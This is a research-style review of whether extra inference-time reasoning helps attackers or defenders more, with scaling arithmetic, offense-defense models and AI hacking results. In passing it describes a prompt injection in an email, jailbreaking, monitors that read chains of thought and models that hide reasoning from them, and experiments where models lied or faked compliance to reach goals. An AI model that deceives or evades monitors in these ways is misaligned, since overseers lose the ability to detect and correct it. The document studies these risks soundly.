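# Does inference-time reasoning strengthen strategic and adversarial skills more than ordinary ones?

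## Background: what extra reasoning is and how its effect is measured

Inference-time reasoning, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it answers a question. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and every token requires computation. A model therefore uses more computation when it writes more before answering or makes several attempts. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, and the text of those steps is its chain of thought.

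Extra computation of this kind improves results in mathematics and programming, and also in potentially harmful tasks such as breaking into computer systems. Researchers disagree about whether it helps both equally. Some expect attackers to gain most, others expect defenders to, and a third group thinks the gain depends on how much usable feedback a task gives the model, regardless of who is using it. Testing any of these views requires carefully defining "more reasoning" and choosing how to measure its effect.

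### Ways of spending more compute

The simplest form of extra reasoning is a longer chain of thought. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude method for controlling its length, called budget forcing. A reasoning model normally writes a special token when it has finished thinking. To shorten the thinking, the researchers insert that token early and take whatever answer the model has reached. To prolong it, they block the token and add the word "Wait", which encourages the model to go back over its work.

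Commercial models now have a setting that adjusts how much they reason. *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, lists five levels from low to max. It describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", because a model on low effort still thinks about sufficiently hard problems. Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain from extra effort by the middle level, and the benefit of higher levels varies by task.

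A model can also use compute by taking actions. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. More turns give the model more chances to test guesses and fix mistakes. The software that runs the loop is called the agent framework, or harness.

Long runs eventually fill the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The framework can then drop the oldest text or use context compaction, in which the model summarises the run so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) illustrates how much this choice matters on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The benchmark's official framework discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest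 moves as the record grew. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this framework. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

All of these are forms of serial scaling, which puts the extra compute into one longer attempt. Parallel scaling spreads it over several separate attempts and then picks one answer by majority vote, running tests or asking a model to judge. The two differ in waiting time as well as in results. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, count total tokens separately from sequential tokens, which must be generated one after another. Ten simultaneous attempts of 10,000 tokens each use 100,000 total tokens but take about as long as one attempt.

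Neither one long session nor many independent attempts is always the better way to use tokens. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, ran four commercial agents for up to 100 million tokens on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code. They rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale, used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times in eleven. The best of ten independent attempts beats one further attempt equally often, so independent attempts gain exactly 400 points each time the token budget grows tenfold. In one long session, several agents at first gained points faster than that rate, but all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355.

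### Scaling curves

A scaling curve plots success against compute. The compute axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor, because returns fall off steeply. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once parallel attempts have solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more compute.

The slope of such a curve is the gain per tenfold, meaning the percentage points of success that a model adds when its token budget grows by a factor of ten. A model that solves 30% of tasks with one million tokens and 42% with ten million has gained 12 points per tenfold. For budgets b1 and b2 with success rates y1 and y2, the general formula is

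(y2 − y1) / log10(b2 / b1).

A rise of 6 points over one doubling of the budget is therefore equivalent to 6 / 0.301, or about 20 points per tenfold increase. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applies this formula to the last doubling to see whether the score is still rising. If it is, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes this point about safety testing in particular.

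Most curves of score against amount of reasoning eventually flatten, as individual models' curves typically do on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. More thinking can also go with worse answers. When Agarwal and colleagues sorted answers to hard problems by length, DeepSeek's R1 was right in 61% of its shorter attempts and 48% of its longer ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its shorter attempts and 45% of its longer ones. They compared attempts that happened to differ in length and did not make any model think longer, so the figures are at best suggestive evidence of how longer thinking affects accuracy.

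There is a theoretical reason to expect some such losses. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) analyses a much simplified model that estimates the weights in a linear regression and revises its estimate step by step. In this model, extra steps can make the estimate worse if the training data barely covered the skills that the task needs. If this carries over to large models, attack tasks and ordinary tasks could have different slopes merely because developers trained more heavily on one kind of task.

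The measure of how much a model reasons needs as much scrutiny as the measure of how well it performs. A reasoning budget sets only an upper limit, and a model may stop well short of it. An effort setting is an even looser measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six effort settings. On the standard framework, the run at "max" scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000. The run at "none" scored 35.2% and cost nearly $50,000, and the run at "low" scored only 17.5%. A plot of score against effort setting would therefore look quite different from a plot of score against cost.

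### Repeated attempts

The arithmetic of parallel attempts is simple if the attempts are independent. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts and about 87% in a hundred. A model that looks nearly useless on a single try can be fairly dependable for someone who can make a hundred attempts.

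In the same example, going from one attempt to ten adds 16 points, from ten to a hundred adds 68, and from a hundred to a thousand adds 13, even though the model's skill stays constant. Two studies that sample different parts of the same curve could therefore report very different gains per tenfold increase in attempts.

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Earlier work summarised in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pass@k can follow predictable power laws in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its safety training forbids), so retrying helps with ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

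However, real attempts are seldom independent. A model that lacks a fact will lack it on every try, and a hundred attempts based on the same mistaken assumption are little better than one. Suppose the 2% is an average over many tasks, where each attempt has a 10% chance of success on a fifth of the tasks and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts per task then solve about 20% of the tasks, not the 87% the formula predicts. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average success rate, the formula gives an upper limit, and that the chance of at least one success is below this limit when attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

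A success also has to be recognised before anyone can use it. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models each write three candidate programs for each of 100 programming problems. When each model judged its own candidates, it submitted a correct program in 376 of 500 cases. Picking the candidate that passed the most of the problem's public examples raised that to 453 with the same programs. The gap was partly due to the models' judging step, which often returned no usable choice. A checker is whatever indicates whether an attempt has worked, here a handful of examples, and it can be wrong.

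### What "gains more" has to mean

Testing whether extra reasoning strengthens adversarial skills more than ordinary ones requires running the same model at several reasoning budgets on both kinds of task, then comparing the gains on a common scale. A high hacking score at one large budget is not evidence either way, because the model might have scored just as high at a small one.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing a comparable scale. The three results below are invented, and all describe one model whose budget has grown tenfold. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing.

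| Task | Small budget | Large budget | Gain in points | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-finding | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Mathematics | 50% | 70% | 20 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Programming | 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.1 | 5.4 |

The same model's gains from extra reasoning rank differently depending on how they are measured. Mathematics gains most in percentage points, while exploit-finding has the largest proportional increase in success rate. When gains are measured by the change in odds, exploit-finding and programming tie, and mathematics comes last.

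Floors and ceilings can also hide the effect of extra reasoning. A task that the model already solves 98% of the time can gain at most two points, and a task far beyond its reach stays at zero whatever the budget. In the ARC Prize results, reasoning effort moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 45 points on the standard framework. On a second framework, which kept the model's reasoning between moves, all six effort settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so from those scores alone, effort would seem hardly to matter in these games.

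Medical statisticians have known for decades that an effect can be larger in one group when measured as a difference and smaller when measured as a ratio. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this with data on lung cancer. Among people never exposed to asbestos, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers and 0.95% for smokers. Among people who had been exposed, it was 0.67% and 4.5%. Smoking added far more percentage points of risk for the exposed group, but it multiplied their risk by less (6.7 times, against 8.6 for the unexposed). The tutorial recommends looking at both scales, and using differences when the question is how many people an intervention would help. By the same logic, percentage points are suited to measuring how many more attacks would succeed in every hundred. Odds are more useful for comparing tasks that start from very different levels, though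 they become unstable when there are very few successes or failures.

Some results hold on any scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on the statistics of psychology experiments, sets out the rule that some rescaling can remove the difference in slope between the lines for two conditions unless the lines cross. So if exploit-finding scores start below mathematics scores and end above them, exploit-finding has gained more on every scale. The ranking of gains also holds on every scale if the two start at the same score, which is a good reason to pick tasks that the model finds equally hard at the smallest budget.

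### Four comparisons that studies mix up

To isolate the effect of extra reasoning, a study must compare a model with itself, changing only how long it reasons or how many attempts it makes. Much of the published evidence comes from studies with other designs.

A common substitute is to compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one. The two were trained differently, which may have changed what they know and how readily they comply, as well as how long they reason. Ordinary models also reason to some degree. The two ordinary models that Agarwal and colleagues tested wrote more on harder problems, as did the six reasoning models.

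Comparing an older model with a more capable one mixes the effect of reasoning with even more other differences. Anthropic notes that Claude Fable 5 at its lower effort settings often outperforms earlier models at their second-highest setting. Yang and colleagues measured the gains from extra compute alongside those from using a stronger model. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 76.7% with one answer to 86.7% with three answers and a judging step, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95.0% with one answer. On office-style tasks carried out across several apps, extra compute raised the DeepSeek model's score from 48.7% to at most 51.2%, while Opus scored 92.5%. Attributing the whole gap between the two models to reasoning would greatly overstate its effect.

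The agent framework also affects scores. At maximum effort, changing only the framework raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. If researchers test a model's hacking in a carefully built framework but its medical knowledge in a plain chat window, hacking scores may rise more steeply with extra reasoning because of the framework.

### Skill and willingness

A raw success rate reflects both a model's skill, meaning what it can do when it tries, and its willingness to try. Developers train models to refuse many harmful requests, so a model is far more likely to refuse an attack task it could complete than a mathematics problem it could solve.

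Suppose a model attempts 40% of the harmful requests it receives and succeeds in 50% of those attempts, for an overall success rate of 20%. Given more time to think, it attempts only 20% of the requests but succeeds in 80% of those attempts, for an overall rate of 16%. Its score falls even though it has become much better at the harmful tasks, and anyone who got around its refusals would benefit from that improvement. Reporting refusals separately solves part of this problem.

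Deception experiments also differ in what they measure. When researchers instruct a model to deceive, they measure how well it can do so, but when they only give it a goal and observe, they measure how often it chooses to deceive under those conditions. Extra reasoning may affect these two quantities differently.

### The tasks compared

The ordinary tasks are these:

- Mathematics covers problems with a definite answer or a checkable proof, from school competitions to research.
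- In software engineering, the model writes or repairs code, usually against a set of tests.
- Medical tasks ask for clinical advice or a diagnosis, which graders compare with an answer key or with criteria that physicians have written.

The strategic and adversarial tasks are more varied:

- Exploit-finding means discovering and using a security flaw, often in a capture-the-flag task, where the model breaks into a test system to retrieve a secret string.
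- Cyber defence means finding such flaws in order to fix them, or noticing an intrusion and stopping it.
- Jailbreaking pits a model that searches for a prompt to defeat safety training against a model that tries to hold to that training.
- Persuasion tasks measure how far a model's arguments change what people, or other models, believe or do.
- In negotiation, a model bargains with a counterpart whose interests partly conflict with its own.
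- Games with hidden information, such as poker, require decisions when each player can see only part of what matters.
- Oversight sets a monitor, a model that reads another model's actions or chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour that the other model may be trying to hide.

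## The view that extra reasoning favours attackers

People who expect attackers to gain most from extra reasoning usually start from an old problem in computer security, which is that a defender has to guard every way into a system while an attacker needs only one. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers (2025) connects this problem to the rising cost of running the best AI models.

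### Concentrated and spread spending

Automation has traditionally helped defenders. A spam filter or virus scanner costs almost nothing to run once it is built, so a company can use it on every machine. Withers argues that the most capable AI models could break this pattern, because they perform better the longer they run, and running them costs money. A defender has to pay to run them across the whole attack surface, meaning every program, account and device someone might get in through, while an attacker can choose a small part of it and spend heavily there.

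Suppose a company has 1,000 software components and a thorough AI review costs $10,000 per component. Reviewing everything costs $10 million, and the company must pay again when its code changes. An attacker who examines five components pays $50,000. If a review cost $1, the company could check everything for $1,000, and the attacker's freedom to choose which components to examine would matter much less.

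How large the attacker's advantage is depends on how steeply the chance of finding a flaw rises with spending. Suppose both sides have the same total budget, which the defender spreads evenly over the 1,000 components and the attacker spends on one. The attacker then spends a thousand times as much on that component as the defender does, which is three tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase adds 12 percentage points to the chance of finding a flaw, the attacker's chance is 36 points higher than the defender's. If each adds 2 points, the difference is only 6. Withers accepts that the argument depends on how much future tools benefit from extra inference spending.

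Withers expects extra reasoning to keep helping attackers, because complex software contains an effectively inexhaustible number of flaws. Falling prices may not help defenders much. The price of any given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but developers still launch their most advanced models at tens of dollars per million output tokens.

The same reasoning applies outside computer security. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as acquiring the information needed to access chemical or biological weapons. Extra inference compute would let weaker models reach the required level, and a person with few tasks can use a lot of compute on each.

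Withers also expects AI to speed up attacks, because sophisticated operations now take months of human preparation. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models open flaws as a queue that attackers and defenders work through. When AI speeds up both sides equally, the average size of the attack surface stays the same, but successful exploits happen more often. When only attackers use AI, the expected attack surface grows from about 42% to 81% on the paper's scale. Accounts of real incidents "do not establish a measured advantage for either offense or defense", according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026).

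Withers presents all this as a possibility. The report gives it more space than the case for defenders because such a shift would be so destabilising, "not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger". In a podcast interview (Frazier and Withers 2025, *Scaling Laws*), Withers said that most of the arguments for AI helping defenders still applied, and that inference costs were not yet a big deal. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper written after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, goes further. It warns that defenders cannot keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers.

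### One success against full coverage

An attacker who has a 2% chance of succeeding on each try and makes 100 independent tries will get in at least once about 87% of the time.

Now take a defender with 20 separate points to protect, each of which holds with 99% probability. The chance that all of them hold is

0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

A defender who is 99% reliable at each of the 20 points therefore loses at least one of them 18% of the time. To hold all 20 points 99% of the time, the defender would need to be about 99.95% reliable at each, a failure rate 20 times lower.

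However, the 87% figure leaves out anything the defender might do with the same technology. If the defender uses extra reasoning to find and fix the easier flaws first, and this cuts the attacker's chance per try from 2% to 0.1%, the attacker's chance over 100 tries becomes

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%.

The attacker would now need about 2,000 tries to get back to 87%. Making each try 20 times less likely to succeed cancels out a 20-fold increase in the number of tries. So although an attacker needs only one success, who benefits from extra reasoning depends on whether attackers can multiply or improve their tries faster than defenders can make each one harder.

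There is some evidence that extra reasoning can help the defender when the target is itself an AI model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that more inference compute made models harder to mislead with adversarial inputs, especially if developers had first trained them to resist such attacks. The same may not hold for flaws in ordinary software.

Real intrusions also take several steps. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the probability of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs" because any one path is enough, but every step on that path has to work. Suppose there are 20 independent paths of five steps each, and the attacker has a 50% chance at each step. Each path has about a 3% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 47%. If extra reasoning raises the attacker's chance per step to 60%, the chance of a breach rises to 80%. If the defender's reasoning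 lowers it to 40%, the chance of a breach falls to 19%. When attacks take many steps, small changes in either side's skill can therefore have a large effect on the outcome.

### Cost per successful compromise

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a related argument about cost, which is that many organisations are safe mainly because skilled attackers are scarce. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intruder, because anyone that skilled has more valuable targets. If AI does the difficult parts of an attack cheaply, it becomes worthwhile to attack such companies too, even if a person still directs the operation. Irregular gives no cost figures to support this argument, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it is a security company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models.

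If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c / p. Irregular expects this cost to fall as models improve, because attempts will take fewer iterations, succeed more often, or both. Defenders have to review every change and investigate every alert, including those from failed attacks.

The technology writer Drew Breunig (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that in AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Breunig put the cost at roughly $12,500 per attempt, which works out at about $42,000 per success. According to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, the best model by July 2026 succeeded in seven of ten attempts. At the same price per attempt, the cost per success would be about $18,000.

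That drop comes from better models, though, and longer reasoning may not have the same effect. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 6 points, going from 2% to 8% makes success four times as likely at twice the price, so the cost per success halves. Going from 30% to 36% raises the cost per success by two thirds, and the attacker would do better to spend the money on two separate attempts at the old budget. Extra reasoning therefore makes compromises cheaper mainly on hard targets, where short attempts almost always fail.

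### Planning in private

Another argument for this view is that training a model to reason teaches it the skills an attacker needs. Withers makes the main points of this argument but doesn't combine them. Developers of reasoning models built on habits that earlier language models had only in a basic form, such as checking their work, backtracking, breaking problems down and working backward from a goal. An intruder needs these habits because most attempts to break in fail, and the failures often contain clues. Hacking also resembles StarCraft and Dota, video games in which players have limited information about their opponents' actions. AI systems approached human-level play in both games through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions.

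Attackers might also benefit from reasoning in private. A model that thinks before it acts can compare several lies or bargaining offers without its target seeing any of them. A bluff only works if the target cannot see the reasoning behind it. If this is right, extra reasoning should help with deception, negotiation, intrusion and jailbreaks by autonomous agents in a way that it does not help with mathematics, where hiding the working has no benefit.

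The weakness of this argument is that most of these habits help with almost any hard task. Backtracking helps with a proof or a faulty program as much as with an intrusion. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, so ordinary tasks might well gain just as much. Withers notes that it is much harder to check automatically whether a step in an intrusion has brought the attacker closer to the goal.

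Anticipating an opponent is a more distinctive skill, but practising on mathematics problems may not teach it, because they involve no opponent. The game-playing systems learned it by playing against opponents during training, which is different from thinking longer during a game. Defenders can plan in private too, for example when setting a trap for an intruder. Withers also cites experiments in which models lied or faked compliance to achieve their goals. Those experiments are evidence about willingness to deceive, but they do not establish that longer reasoning improves deception more than it improves other skills.

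### Independent, unlimited and unnoticed attempts

The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, that the attacker can make all 100 of them and that nobody reacts to the failures. Each assumption holds in only some attacks.

The programmer antirez, replying to the idea that security is a contest over who uses more tokens, challenged the assumption that repeated runs of a model are independent. Antirez argued that repeated runs eventually exhaust the model's possible lines of thought, after which its intelligence is the limit. The example was a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that appears only when a missing check, a number that overflows and a branch of code that should never run in that state are combined. Weaker models that antirez tried sometimes flagged one of these as suspicious but did not identify how they fitted together.

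Attackers are also limited by money, but it is not clear that they have reached the point where spending more stops improving results. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on two simulated attacks by up to 59%, with no plateau, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to do this.

The assumption that failures go unnoticed matters a great deal. Suppose that each failed try carries a 5% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker with a 2% chance per try then succeeds before being shut out with probability

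0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%,

however many tries the attacker had planned. This is a third of the original 87%. Trying to hide does not fully solve the problem, because, as *Whetstones* (2026) points out, every technique for evading detection gives defenders something new to look for.

Laboratory tests have often left this risk out. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. In one scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an active defender, Claude Opus 4.6, tripled the time the attacker needed to break in by changing the network's passwords and other credentials before the attacker could use them.

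Even so, attackers no longer depend on badly protected targets. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the simulation as a hardened company network with no planted attack path.

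Attackers can also do much of their work out of sight. Someone who downloads a program to their own computer and searches it for flaws can fail thousands of times without alerting anyone. Their advantage is therefore greater when they can study a copy of the target than when they have to probe a live system that someone is watching.

### Repetition or reasoning

The coverage calculation does not involve reasoning. The chance of success per try stays at 2%, and the attacker succeeds by making more tries, as a simple password-guessing program does. Longer reasoning matters only if it raises the chance per try enough to help the attacker more than spending the same money on extra tries.

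Withers's cost argument applies to both uses of compute, since longer runs and more runs both cost money. It is about what each side has to attack or protect, so it could be correct even if extra reasoning improved attacking and defending skills equally. The argument from private planning is that attacking skills themselves improve faster, which is a stronger claim. A study of scaling curves can test that claim directly, but testing Withers's argument also requires knowing how much the defender has to protect.

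### What the view predicts

If reasoning improves attacking skills faster than other skills, a model given more tokens to reason with should improve more at finding exploits than at mathematics, programming or medical questions that the same model found equally hard at the smallest token budget. It should also improve more at breaking into a network than at investigating an intrusion. Researchers can test this second prediction by comparing the model's gains on capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark with its gains on investigation exercises based on Splunk, a tool for searching security logs.

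If the private-planning argument is right, extra reasoning should also improve performance more in persuasion, bargaining and games with hidden information than in tasks without an opponent. Much of that additional gain should disappear if the opponent can read the model's chain of thought.

Withers's argument implies that when an attacker and a defender use the same model, the attacker should win more often as their budgets grow in proportion, and that the effect should be larger when the defender has more to protect. An early result gives this little support. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other in live contests and found no statistically significant advantage for attackers when defenders also had to keep their services running. However, those contests lasted only 15 minutes, which left little time for the long, expensive runs Withers has in mind.

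If Irregular's argument is right, small organisations that skilled intruders used to ignore should start to face sophisticated attacks. To attribute that change to longer reasoning, researchers would also have to show that better or cheaper models alone did not cause it.

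## The view that extra reasoning favours defenders

Extra reasoning could make models better at attacking and still leave attackers worse off if defenders benefit from it more. Some people who expect this think of the defender as an AI model that someone is trying to manipulate, some as an overseer watching a model for misbehaviour, and others as a company looking for flaws in its own software.

### Checking a request against the rules

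Developers often teach a model to resist attacks by training it on examples of them, a method called adversarial training. The model may still fail against an attack that differs from the examples. Longer reasoning might protect it against a wider range of attacks, because the model can work out what a request would achieve and compare that with its rules before it answers.

Suppose an email assistant is summarising a message that includes the line "forward the last ten invoices to this address". If it responds at once, it may treat the line as an instruction. With time to think, it can notice that the line came from the sender, that the user asked only for a summary, and that under its rules only the user can give it instructions. It can do this without having seen the trick before. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives early support to this idea.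 In many cases, attacks succeeded less often as models thought for longer, even though the models hadn't been trained on those attacks.

The argument works only if the rules are enough to decide whether the model should answer. If a rule allows information in some contexts and forbids it in others, an attacker can invent an acceptable context, and a model that applies the rule perfectly will answer. An attacker may also trick the model into thinking about the wrong thing, or into not thinking at all.

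Reasoning also doesn't help a model apply its rules unless the model has been trained to follow them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Longer thinking would then make the model more useful to an attacker.

### Reasoning that an overseer can read

A reasoning model does much of its extra work in words. If it plans to deceive someone, the plan may appear in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it before the model acts. The target can't see the private planning that might help an attacker, but the company running the model usually can.

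Reasoning models could be easier to oversee than ordinary ones because a monitor can read their reasoning. A developer can often get the same level of skill from a large model that answers quickly or a smaller one that thinks for longer, and the smaller one produces more text to check. The text's monitorability, meaning how much a monitor can learn from it, doesn't depend only on its length, because a chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer. Researchers have also built models that do some of their reasoning in numerical states instead of words, which would leave a monitor with less to read.

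Even perfectly honest written reasoning would not help defenders against a criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, because nobody else sees it. The argument is much stronger for models that misbehave while working for a company, and for people who misuse a model through a company's service.

### Searching first

A software company can run an attacker's search for flaws on its own code before the attacker does. It has the source code and can test in private, and once it has fixed a flaw on every user's machine, no one can exploit it.

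*The zero-days are numbered*, published by Mozilla in April 2026, makes the most confident case for this view, concluding that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find every one. Mozilla's engineers fixed 22 security flaws in its Firefox browser after searching the code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and then 271 after searching with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla had long relied on fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail, but some parts of a browser are hard to test that way. A few elite researchers found many of the remaining flaws by reasoning through the source code. The shortage of such experts favoured attackers, who could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw. If models make every flaw easy to find, attackers lose that advantage.

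Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) reported that AI-written flaw reports, often worthless in 2025, now usually point to a real bug, but it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain overall. Mozilla's increase from 22 flaws to 271 also came with a change of model, so it does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

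### Offensive-then-defensive scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. They counted zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let A and D be the attacker's and defender's effort, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days is

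min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. If both sides make the same effort, each finds any given flaw with the same probability, q. The attacker then knows about a flaw that the defender has missed with probability

q(1 − q).

With ten flaws, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average when q is 0.1, 2.5 when q is 0.5, and 0.9 when q is 0.9. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker new ways in. Past q = 0.5, the defender has found so many flaws that further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

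Eric Rescorla questioned in 2005 whether searching for flaws was worthwhile at all. He argued that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so fixing it achieves little. That is true at the low end of the curve, where q is 0.1 and the defender will have found only one in ten of the flaws the attacker finds, but not when q is 0.9 and the defender will have found nine in ten.

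The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover every weak point completely. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is worth much less than half as much if it covers only half the border. Missile defence probably doesn't fit the pattern. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot fill the sky with them, so doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected number of hits. Software flaws fit better because a fixed flaw normally stays fixed. Jailbreaks and persuasion may be closer to missile defence, since blocking one prompt or argument leaves many variants of it unblocked.

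An average of 0.9 zero-days can still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one. If the ten flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one is 94% at q = 0.5 and 61% at q = 0.9. It falls below 10% only when q reaches about 0.99.

Extra reasoning may take a long time to get defenders that far. The formula assumes that finds grow in proportion to effort, but scaling curves usually show diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in compute added 12 points to q, going from 0.5 to 0.9 would take more than 2,000 times as much compute. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that diminishing returns do not remove the basic pattern but could greatly delay the stage that favours defenders.

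### Unequal search power

If the attacker finds each flaw with probability a and the defender with probability d, the chance that a flaw becomes a zero-day is a(1 − d). With ten flaws and a = d = 0.5, the attacker has 2.5 zero-days on average. In the earlier example of an attacker who concentrates on one component, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw was 36 percentage points higher than the defender's. That lead (a = 0.86, d = 0.5) raises the average to 4.3. If the defender has the same lead instead, the average falls to 0.7.

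Early access to the best models can give defenders a lead over attackers, but only until attackers get models of similar quality. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla believes it found many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. With a correlation of 0.5 between their discoveries, the attacker's average at q = 0.5 falls from 2.5 zero-days to 1.25, and with perfect correlation and equal effort it falls to zero.

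Evidence from Firefox suggests that different models find only some of the same flaws. After Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws found with Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber identified 81 previously undisclosed ones, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of these may have been in newer code, and GPT-6 Cyber may be better at finding flaws, so the figures do not give a reliable estimate of how closely the two models' findings correlate.

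### Slow patching

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users have the fix. Let r be the share of the defender's finds that users receive fixes for before an attacker can exploit them. With equal search power, each flaw is now open to the attacker with probability q(1 − rq). For ten flaws, the averages are:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (q) | All fixes arrive in time | 80% arrive in time | 50% arrive in time |
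|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The turning point is at q = 1/(2r). If half or fewer of the fixes arrive in time, more searching by both sides never helps the defender.

Publishing a fix can help an attacker who is bad at finding flaws, because the code changes show where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this for the research group Epoch AI. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of compute, the model built an attack that worked against six recent Firefox releases and could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

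Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to the Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). The model also found an unpublished flaw that let it escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. Mozilla had been searching Firefox for flaws with stronger models since February, but fixed this one only after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

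Suppose the defender finds nine of ten flaws and the attacker would find only one. If every fix is installed instantly, the attacker has 0.1 zero-days on average. If 20% of the fixes are public but not yet installed, and the attacker can work out the flaw from each one, that adds 1.8 usable flaws, so nearly all of the attacker's opportunities come from the defender's search.

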